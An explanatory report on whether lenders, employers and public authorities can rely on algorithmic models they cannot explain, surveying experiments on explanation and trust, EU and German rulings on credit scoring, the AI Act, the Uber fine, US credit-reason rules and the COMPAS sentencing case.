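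The team gave jurors an accuracy level for each system, chosen to make the choice clear rather than to match real performance. The witnesses may have influenced the votes too. In the medical cases, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who have had strokes, but in the other cases they were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. Also, 36 people can't represent a country precisely. On recruitment, Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the random forest.

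If the pattern holds more widely, the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility may be smallest in the fields where people most object to it. Jurors wanted explanations most in criminal justice, where models mostly use tabular records and a short rule list did about as well as COMPAS. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation should vary by field.

### Trust is something else

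An explanation can increase understanding without increasing trust. In the admissions experiment, people who scored much better on the quiz trusted the algorithm no more than the group that saw only a list. One participant thought the algorithm was probably reliable because it considered so many factors, but felt "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input formula than in the hidden eight-input model, but they didn't follow it any more closely.

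Trust can also rise without any evidence of better understanding. Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale when people got an explanation. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 or 4.33, depending on the type of explanation.

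The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. It is reasonable to want that from a court, but the release includes no measure of whether people understood the AI better or could tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. If an explanation discourages appeals against wrong rulings as much as against right ones, it makes the court look better while leaving more mistakes uncorrected. An agency that wants to show that its explanations work should therefore test whether people can use them, for example to find an error in their own case.

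People may also react differently to real cases than to imagined ones. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice*, a review published in July 2026, found no study of what happened to people after British justice bodies used AI to help sort, advise on or decide their cases.

### Are human experts any easier to understand?

Judges, recruiters and doctors can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because these critics overestimate how transparent people can be. On this view, if a bank replaces a loan officer with a black box, applicants may lose less insight into the decision than they think.

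Experiments by the marketing researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022), support the point about overestimation. Participants read about a decision on a defendant's risk of reoffending, a medical scan or a job interview, and felt they understood the process better when a human expert made the decision than when an algorithm did. When the researchers first asked participants to explain the process, their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, and fell further for the human. In some cases the difference disappeared.

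People seem to assume that an expert thinks as they do. After participants considered how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less well, but considering how they differed from an algorithm didn't change how well they felt they understood it. These experiments measured how well people felt they understood, so they show that the feeling is unreliable but can't show that a radiologist and a neural network are equally hard to understand.

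Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to reject it. The argument assumes that opaque algorithms are at least as transparent as human deciders, and that if so, asking for more transparent algorithms is a mistake. Even if the comparison is right, the conclusion doesn't clearly follow. A hospital that discovers its doctors can't explain their diagnoses could ask for better explanations from both the doctors and the software. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

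One reason to treat people and algorithms differently is that people can answer questions and bear responsibility. An applicant can ask an admissions officer to consider an unusual circumstance, and one participant in the admissions experiment objected to the algorithm because it offered no such chance. An official's stated reason may not be the real cause of the decision, but the official can still be held to it in later cases. A judge who releases one defendant for having a steady job has to explain why the next defendant with a steady job stays in custody. A superior can also overrule or discipline an official who gives bad reasons.

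An auditor can also test an algorithm without understanding how it works, as long as they have access to it. They can rerun it on 10,000 cases, changing only the applicant's age each time, which nobody can do with a judge. A black box that outsiders can test may therefore be easier to hold to account in some ways than an expert who gives fluent reasons.

When an algorithm is used, there are still people who can be questioned, since somebody chose it and decided how to use it. Jurors in the medical cases asked who would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and the model's complexity doesn't determine the answer. Nussberger and colleagues recall a scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials in charge blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

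## What must lenders, employers and other firms explain?

A firm that refuses a loan, rejects a job applicant or blocks a driver's account usually has to explain what it did with that person's data, not how its whole model works. A general description is enough to meet some European duties, while American lenders have to give the specific reasons for a refusal. Firms that use complex models can meet most of these duties. They have difficulty mainly when they need to know which facts about a person lowered their score.

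### Who can ask under European data protection law?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whatever kind of model a firm uses. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

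Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone can ask a firm whether it makes significant decisions about them by solely automated means. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what consequences to expect. Articles 13 and 14 require similar information when the firm collects or obtains the data. At that stage the firm can describe its logic only in general terms, because it hasn't decided anything about the person yet.

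Suppose a bank's neural network recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer reads the file and makes the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, and the bank probably doesn't have to explain the network's logic under Article 15 either. If the bank lets a ten-line points table refuse people automatically, both articles apply. A firm can therefore reduce its duties under the GDPR by having a person make the decision, without making the model easier to understand.

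That person must have real influence, however. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority proposed draft guidance in March 2025 that requires reviewers to have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case calls for it. The regulator also found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, so many people who could ask for it probably don't.

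### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, and applicants could once be left without a full explanation from either. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. A bank could reply that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. One applicant who was refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA provided the score and an outline of the method but withheld the weights, which it called a trade secret.

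The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, when it held in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to a paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag, scoring therefore counts as an automated decision only under certain conditions.

The condition is hard for applicants to prove because they can't see how much the bank relied on the score. In July 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Munich saw no basis for an order against automated scoring where the claimant hadn't shown that anyone had made a decision largely because of the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

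Regulators have applied Article 22 beyond banks. In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled that certain automated credit scores were unlawful under the article. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. Whether the company could use a score depended on what it did with the result, so a simpler formula alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

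### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. CK had a good credit score and wanted to know what had gone wrong.

An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least a proper reason for withholding it. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the company had already said enough. CK went to court again, and the Viennese judges asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

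The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access, according to the judgment's central paragraph, quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

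The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation is enough, because most people could not understand either. A firm could therefore publish its entire model and still break Article 15. The Court's reasoning fits the New York apartment experiment, in which seeing an eight-input formula did people more harm than good.

The Court suggested that a firm could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant scored 58 and needed 65. The bureau could rerun the model and tell the applicant that the score would have been 71 without two missed payments, but only 60 with an extra €500 of monthly income. It could do this with a points table or with thousands of trees, since it needs only the model's outputs. (Whether answers like these are faithful enough to the model is a separate question.)

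This won't be easy with every complex model. If a score depends on hundreds of inputs, thousands of small changes might have altered the result, and someone has to choose which ones to report. The firm must also describe the principles behind this person's result. Saying "We use machine learning on your payment history" would describe the method without explaining the refusal. The ruling therefore requires more than a general description, but not a full account of the model.

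Firms can't avoid the duty to explain by citing trade secrets. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. A judge may therefore see more of a model than the applicant does. The Court ruled that Austria couldn't, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

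### Does the firm have to reveal its weights?

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question in four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the court allowed all four of SCHUFA's appeals and sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which had ruled against SCHUFA a year earlier. But the federal judges' reasons help consumers in several ways.

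In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the stored data and the scores it had given companies over the previous 12 months, with a risk rating for each type of data. These types included past payment defaults, recent credit activity, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. Despite the letters, the parties still disagreed in court about how much each type had counted.

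According to Rijo, the judges held that SCHUFA owes people an explanation when a company accepted or rejected them because of their SCHUFA score. It must explain how it rated each type of data and the relative weight of those ratings. SCHUFA can't refuse to explain merely by calling its method a business secret. The judges also named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

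Dresden now has to check for each score whether a company's decision depended on it. The judges also doubted whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which it calculates only for consumers themselves. If no bank or shop uses that score, it can hardly have determined a company's decision. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that the court found too vague.

The SCHUFA dispute was about secrecy, so nobody had to decide whether the formula was too complex to explain. The duty to explain weights would still be easier to meet with some models than others. A bureau can read the weights directly from an additive model, but a type of data may have no single weight in a model with strong interactions.

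In the earlier lending example with two yes/no questions, the same answer raises one applicant's risk and lowers another's, so its average effect is zero even though it affects every applicant. A lender could explain this with the four-row table, but a list of weights alone would be misleading.

A bureau with a complex model could instead report the weights for one person's score. The judges' reasons, as Rijo describes them, concern how SCHUFA reached the scores it had sent, so the ruling may require an explanation of the individual score. If so, it would put pressure on firms to trace individual results without forcing them to use additive models.

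### New rules for consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, lenders in the EU have had a separate duty under Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Each member state implements it through its own national laws.

Article 18(8) applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell consumers about these rights.

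This duty also applies to the bank that uses both a neural network and a loan officer, which could probably avoid the GDPR's duty. The lender has to give the explanation itself, even if it bought the score, so a bank that relies on a credit bureau needs enough information from the bureau to explain the assessment. If the bureau provides only a score of 58, the lender may be unable to comply, however simple the bureau's formula is.

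The article is too new for courts to have settled how much detail it requires. Its wording allows a complex model if the lender can explain what the automated part did with the consumer's data and how that affected the decision. The directive does bar lenders from assessing people using sensitive data, such as health records, or data from social networks. These limits can lower accuracy, but they apply equally to a points table and a neural network.

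### What does the AI Act add, and when?

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on promotions or dismissals. Two articles deal with explanations, one for the companies that supply these systems and one for the organisations that use them.

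Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe what the system is for, how accurate it is, when it may fail and any features that help explain its output. The bank that buys the system receives these instructions, but its applicants don't.

A black-box model could meet Article 13. Its supplier might state that it has an AUC of 0.78 on recent German borrowers, that it is less reliable for people with short credit histories, and that a score of 0.3 means about three in ten similar borrowers defaulted. A loan officer could then use the score sensibly without understanding how the model produced it. Article 13 requires "sufficient" transparency, which leaves regulators to decide how much more is needed for a particular use.

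Article 86, reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

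This right applies even when a decision isn't fully automated, so it can help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seeing a score. But explaining the system's role is different from explaining its logic. An employer might say that software ranked the applicant 140th out of 200, that a recruiter read only the first 50 applications, and that the ranking used work experience and test results. The employer could give that explanation even if the model were complex. If the applicant asked why their experience had counted for so little, Article 86 wouldn't clearly require an answer.

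Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The Act's amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also leaves the GDPR's protections in place. Someone rejected by a fully automated decision should therefore look to the GDPR first.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of its Chapter III, which include Article 13 and an employer's duty to tell workers that it is using a high-risk system. For Annex III uses, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the uses covered by the delay.

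Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment doesn't list it among the provisions it postpones. It therefore still seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the original date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A refused applicant could argue that the legislators deliberately didn't postpone this right.

A lender has two replies. First, the postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so Article 86 may have no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. Second, the amended Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly from that date. Operators include organisations that use a system, such as lenders. On this reading, a lender that keeps an old model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would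 still have duties under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

The text supports both readings. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, firms are safer acting as if Article 86 already applies. Applicants in 2026 have a better case under the other two laws.

### Uber's fine had little to do with complexity

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced the largest recent penalty in this area, a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If reviews stayed low, it closed some accounts permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended.

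The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the first finding to the complete absence of human intervention. More than 170 drivers had complained through a French human rights group. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, so the ruling is not final.

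Uber disputes part of the account, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, reports that Uber deactivated drivers whose ratings fell below a threshold. A rule such as "we close accounts with an average rating below 4.5" (an invented figure) is about as intelligible as an algorithm can be. Making the rule simpler would not have supplied the missing human review, and its simplicity doesn't help a driver who doesn't know it exists.

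The fraud checks may have been more complex, but complexity wasn't the ground for the finding against them either. The fine is therefore strong evidence that the GDPR can be expensive for firms that automate decisions about people, but only weak evidence that opaque models are expensive. It was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's global turnover, and the maximum is 4 per cent. As PPC Land points out, the published summary doesn't split the fine between the two findings, so nobody can tell from the total how much Uber would have been fined for poor information alone.

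The newer Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whatever model the platform uses. The platform must also give written reasons when an automated system supported such a decision.

The law behind the Uber fine may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the same package as the AI Act amendment. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes that amendment as one strand of the package. The new Article 22 would list the conditions under which firms may make decisions automatically, and would let them do so for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The AI Act amendment had already become law when PPC Land covered the Uber fine in August 2026, but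 the GDPR change was still a proposal. If adopted as proposed, the GDPR change would have more effect on when firms may automate decisions than on what they must explain afterwards.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give "specific reasons" when they refuse credit or take certain other adverse actions, such as closing an account. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them.

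The reasons a lender gives must be accurate and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also describes ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and one applicant scores 52:

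| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Time at current address | 12 | 15 | 3 |

The lender would name missed payments and the age of the oldest account as the main reasons, and might add income. It could do the same with an additive model made of curves. A model made of 500 overlapping trees doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender would first need another way to divide the score among them. The commentary allows various methods, but the lender has to identify the real reasons.

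The commentary on the American duty doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant moved too recently or how long they would need to stay. The lender must also name a true reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see why it matters. An American notice can therefore specify which facts mattered without making the model intelligible.

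The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees much consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders still owe specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It said the law doesn't permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

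Under a second circular, issued in September 2023, lenders couldn't tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample checklist in their notices if the real reason was something else. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. A standard checklist would be less useful for models that use more unusual data.

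Neither circular is in force today. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, which contain no exception for complex models. Applicants can still sue, and the NCLC (2025), a centre for consumer lawyers, has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court. The first circular's main point is harder to dispute than the second's, because a lender that can't identify its reasons can't state them accurately. A lender could dispute the second by arguing that if "length of residence" is specific enough, a broad category from a checklist should be too.

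Employers have fewer duties than lenders to explain their decisions. No general federal law requires an American employer to tell a rejected applicant why a model ranked them low. If the employer relies on a background report from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB argued that this law could also cover algorithmic scores that outside companies sell to employers, but it withdrew the circular on the same day as the other two.

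### From general description to specific reasons

The duties can be roughly ranked, but the last two require different kinds of explanation. The German ruling requires more detail about how a score works, while American law requires the lender to identify the main reasons for the result.

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Could a complex model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
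| AI Act, Article 13 (December 2027 for Annex III uses) | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use the output | Yes, with good documentation |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Everyone whose data the firm uses for fully automated decisions | The general logic and likely consequences | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 (date open to dispute) | A person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Usually |
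| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer, on request | The logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | Yes, if the lender can trace those effects |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after C-203/22 | A person subject to a fully automated decision, on request | How the firm actually used their data to reach the result | Yes, if the firm can trace the result |
| The same article, under the German rulings of October 2026 | A person whose score was decisive, on request | The rating of each type of data and how the bureau weighed them | Harder if the data interact strongly |
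| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refused applicant, with the notice or on request | The specific principal reasons | Only if the lender can identify the true reasons |

None of these duties bans a kind of model. The American rule comes closest, since it in effect stops a lender from using a model if the lender can't identify the reasons for the model's decisions. Whether it can identify them depends on its ability to analyse the model as well as on the model itself, so two lenders with the same boosted trees could be in different legal positions.

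A lender that doubts whether it can trace the results of its black box can switch to an additive model. If the accuracy gap on its own data is as small as the one Krishnamoorthy found for explainable boosting, the lender would lose very little accuracy by meeting even the strictest duty in the table.

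## Can a public authority rely on a model it cannot explain?

A public authority can often rely on a model it cannot explain, depending on the country and the decision. American courts accept fairly general reasons from public agencies and defer to them on technical matters. In France, an authority can't let an algorithm decide a case alone unless it can explain how the algorithm treated the person. In most of the leading court cases, people objected mainly to the algorithms' secrecy rather than their complexity.

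Reasons matter more when the state decides, partly because someone refused a disability benefit can't apply elsewhere, as someone refused by a bank can. A public authority also has only the powers the law gives it, and its reasons help show that it used them properly. Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote an English judge who gave two further grounds for the duty to give reasons: the losing side should know why it lost, and having to write reasons makes a decision more likely to rest on the evidence. They also cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argues that authority without reasons treats a person "as a mere object of the law".

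### What courts ask of officials

English law has been moving towards a general duty to give reasons. In 2017 the Court of Appeal said that authorities should generally give reasons unless they have a proper justification for not doing so. In the same year, the Supreme Court said that authorities must give reasons where judges need them to scrutinise a decision.

American law asks for different things depending on what the agency is doing. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, describe three situations:

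- An agency that chooses whom to inspect or investigate usually owes no explanation, because courts leave that choice to the agency. A tax office could pick returns for audit with a black box and keep its workings confidential.
- An agency that takes away someone's liberty or property, including some welfare benefits, must state its reasons and the evidence it relied on. It doesn't have to write a full legal opinion. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost to the government.
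- An agency that makes a regulation must show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Otherwise a court can strike the regulation down as "arbitrary and capricious".

Judges apply the "arbitrary and capricious" test leniently. Coglianese and Lehr cite a count in which the US Supreme Court upheld the agency in more than 90 per cent of 64 such cases since 1982. Courts defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions.

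This deference can extend to accepting a model without asking why it predicts well, as a federal court did in 2011 in a case about the beluga whales of Cook Inlet in Alaska. A federal agency had listed the whales as endangered after running more than 10,000 trials of a statistical model. The version it chose put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent within 50 years, 26 per cent within 100 and 70 per cent within 300. Alaska objected that the agency had picked this version arbitrarily. The court sided with the agency because independent scientists had reviewed the model, it fitted the observed decline, and Alaska had suggested nothing better.

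But deference has limits. In 2019 the Supreme Court reviewed a government decision to ask about citizenship in the census, and sent it back because the official reason seemed contrived. Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote the Chief Justice's demand for "genuine justifications". An agency that follows a risk score and then invents a plausible reason for the result would be open to the same objection.

### The case for explaining the design

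Coglianese and Lehr argue that American agencies can meet these standards with models nobody can fully explain. They distinguish two kinds of transparency. Fishbowl transparency lets the public see what the government is doing, for example through open meetings and requests for documents. Reasoned transparency means the government says why it acted.

A secret algorithm is mainly a problem of fishbowl transparency. A simple formula can be kept secret just as easily as a complex one, and an agency can fix the problem by requiring disclosure in its contracts or building the model itself. To isolate the effect of complexity, Coglianese and Lehr imagine an agency that publishes everything, including the code and the training data. They also assume that the model's output alone determines the outcome, which is the hardest case. People could then inspect and run the model, but still couldn't explain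 in plain words why it gave someone a high score.

Coglianese and Lehr then go through the legal tests. The constitutional requirement that government action be rational is very weak, and the agency could meet it by disclosing what the model predicts and what its training aimed to optimise. To treat an individual fairly, the agency would also have to provide three things:

1. the data it holds on the person, so that they can correct mistakes;
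2. the model's error rate on test cases;
3. evidence that the program ran correctly and applied the announced procedure.

For a regulation, the agency would have to justify its design choices, answer serious public objections, and show that the model works and that officials use it as intended.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to predict whether claimants are able to work. It could tell a refused claimant what the model predicted, list the medical and employment records it used, and report that the model was wrong in 8 per cent of test cases. Apart from the records, every refused claimant would get the same explanation. If the model were wrong equally often for 10,000 real claimants, 800 would get the wrong result, and none could tell from the explanation whether they were among them. Checking the records would reveal a wrong date of birth, but not that the model gave too much weight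 to age.

Coglianese and Lehr compare the model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a restaurant for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer works and that they used it properly, but doesn't have to explain the physics. However, the restaurant can check the reading with a second thermometer, while a defendant kept in custody because of a predicted crime never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

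Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion is also partly a forecast. The whale case involved conventional statistics and a whole population of animals, so it is weaker evidence of what judges would accept when a model decides one person's claim. They have good reason to expect some leniency there too, because courts weigh the risk of error when they decide what procedure is fair. An agency that can show its model makes fewer mistakes than its staff therefore has a legal argument for using it.

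### What the person still doesn't know

Sarid and Ben-Zvi agree that an agency can explain a model's design, and that this may help detect errors and bias. But they don't think it gives the affected person a reason for the decision. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and, when asked why, describes only how they got the job, under which laws, and what precautions they take against bias. That answer may be true and useful, but it doesn't explain why the claim was refused.

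Their main argument is moral. When the state uses its power against someone, it should treat them as a person who can understand and dispute its grounds for doing so. Information about a model's design doesn't supply those grounds. There is therefore a moral objection to the state relying on a prediction it cannot explain, even when the prediction is correct.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi's second argument is about legality. If a law tells an official to assess how dangerous a defendant is, the official has to show how they did this for that defendant. The official can explain why the office bought a prediction tool, but not how the tool's score answers the legal question. Sarid and Ben-Zvi suggest that legislators could help by expressly authorising such tools, because consulting them would then be part of the official's legal duty. That would address the argument from legality, but the defendant would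 understand no more than before.

An agency might reply that it has a good indirect reason to follow the model, because the model is usually right. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that indirect reasons are most defensible when direct ones don't settle the matter, as when the evidence can't separate two policies and the agency has to choose. An agency that relies on a prediction is in the opposite position, because it believes that facts about this person make one outcome more likely and acts on that belief without being able to say which facts they are.

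Nor do they accept that human officials are just as inscrutable, since an official can usually say which considerations they acted on.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about the cumulative effect of such decisions. The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world "disenchanted" because people believe they could find out how anything works if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi warn that public life could become mysterious again if people regularly lose benefits or visas for reasons nobody can discover, though they can't say how many decisions it would take.

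Sarid and Ben-Zvi concede that the benefits of accurate predictions may often outweigh the drawbacks of using an inscrutable model, so their argument doesn't show that using one is illegal. It therefore conflicts less than it first seems to with Coglianese and Lehr's argument, which is about what American judges will probably accept. Sarid and Ben-Zvi describe what people lose even if judges accept such a model.

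How often anyone has to bear that loss depends on whether more accurate models have to be less intelligible. The comparisons on tabular data suggest that interpretable models often come very close to the accuracy of inscrutable ones, though Sarid and Ben-Zvi doubt that they can match it. If an interpretable model predicts benefit fraud as well as a black box does, an agency that chooses the black box imposes the moral loss without gaining any accuracy.

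### Leaving it to judges, or to good records

Deeks, in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wants judges to work out how much explanation is enough. A court reviewing a regulation may want to know what data the agency used and how it tested the model, while a defendant wants to know what raised their score. Courts would build up what Deeks calls a "common law of xAI" (explainable AI) by deciding such cases one at a time. Agencies would then start to use explainable systems because they expected to be sued. Sentencing judges also have reasons to ask questions, because they must justify the sentence and an appeal court may overturn it.

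This approach would let the legal threshold vary with the decision, which seems sensible. But courts can develop rules only from the cases they get, and someone who doesn't know that an algorithm scored them is unlikely to sue. Judges who defer to agencies on technical matters may also ask for less explanation than Deeks would like.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, think the debate focuses too much on the model. They take their approach from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an authority reached a decision rather than whether it was right. An official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, get the facts right, avoid even the appearance of bias, and not hand the whole decision to someone else. A court can check much of this without knowing how a model works, if the authority kept the right records.

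Cobbe and colleagues divide automated decision-making into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating the results. Suppose a council uses a model to rank families waiting for housing. Its records should show why it bought the model, what data the developers trained it on, what information it had about each family, and how often housing officers departed from the ranking. A judge might find that the council had used an out-of-date income, or that officers had treated the ranking as final. Either could make a decision unlawful, whether the model was a points table or a neural network.

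Their approach works less well for the rule about irrelevant information. A model might use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, and a list of inputs wouldn't reveal this. Cobbe and colleagues recognise the problem and want reviewers to look at the model's inferences and outputs as well. Even then, the family ranked 140th would not learn why it wasn't 40th. Cobbe and colleagues reply that most people care more about what a system is for and what it does to them than about how it works inside, and that they shouldn't have to check the model themselves. They also warn against recording and disclosing everything, because a court can miss the important facts in a mass of files.

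### A prison sentence and a secret formula

The best-known American case concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three of the tool's risk scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

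The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. He appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS wouldn't reveal its formula, so he couldn't test whether his scores were accurate. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know which population the tool had compared him with.

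In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores if they observe certain limits, and that the scores had not been decisive here because other factors independently supported the sentence. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The decision was 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), which also notes that the developer of COMPAS said he hadn't designed it for sentencing.

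Coglianese and Lehr report that, on secrecy, the court pointed out that the company had published a list of the variables. The scores came from Loomis's own answers and public records, so he could check that this information was correct. That is a weak safeguard, because if the formula gave a past arrest twice the weight it deserved, Loomis could confirm that the arrest was on his record and still not find the error. The court did require officials to warn judges in future cases that the formula is proprietary and that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel.

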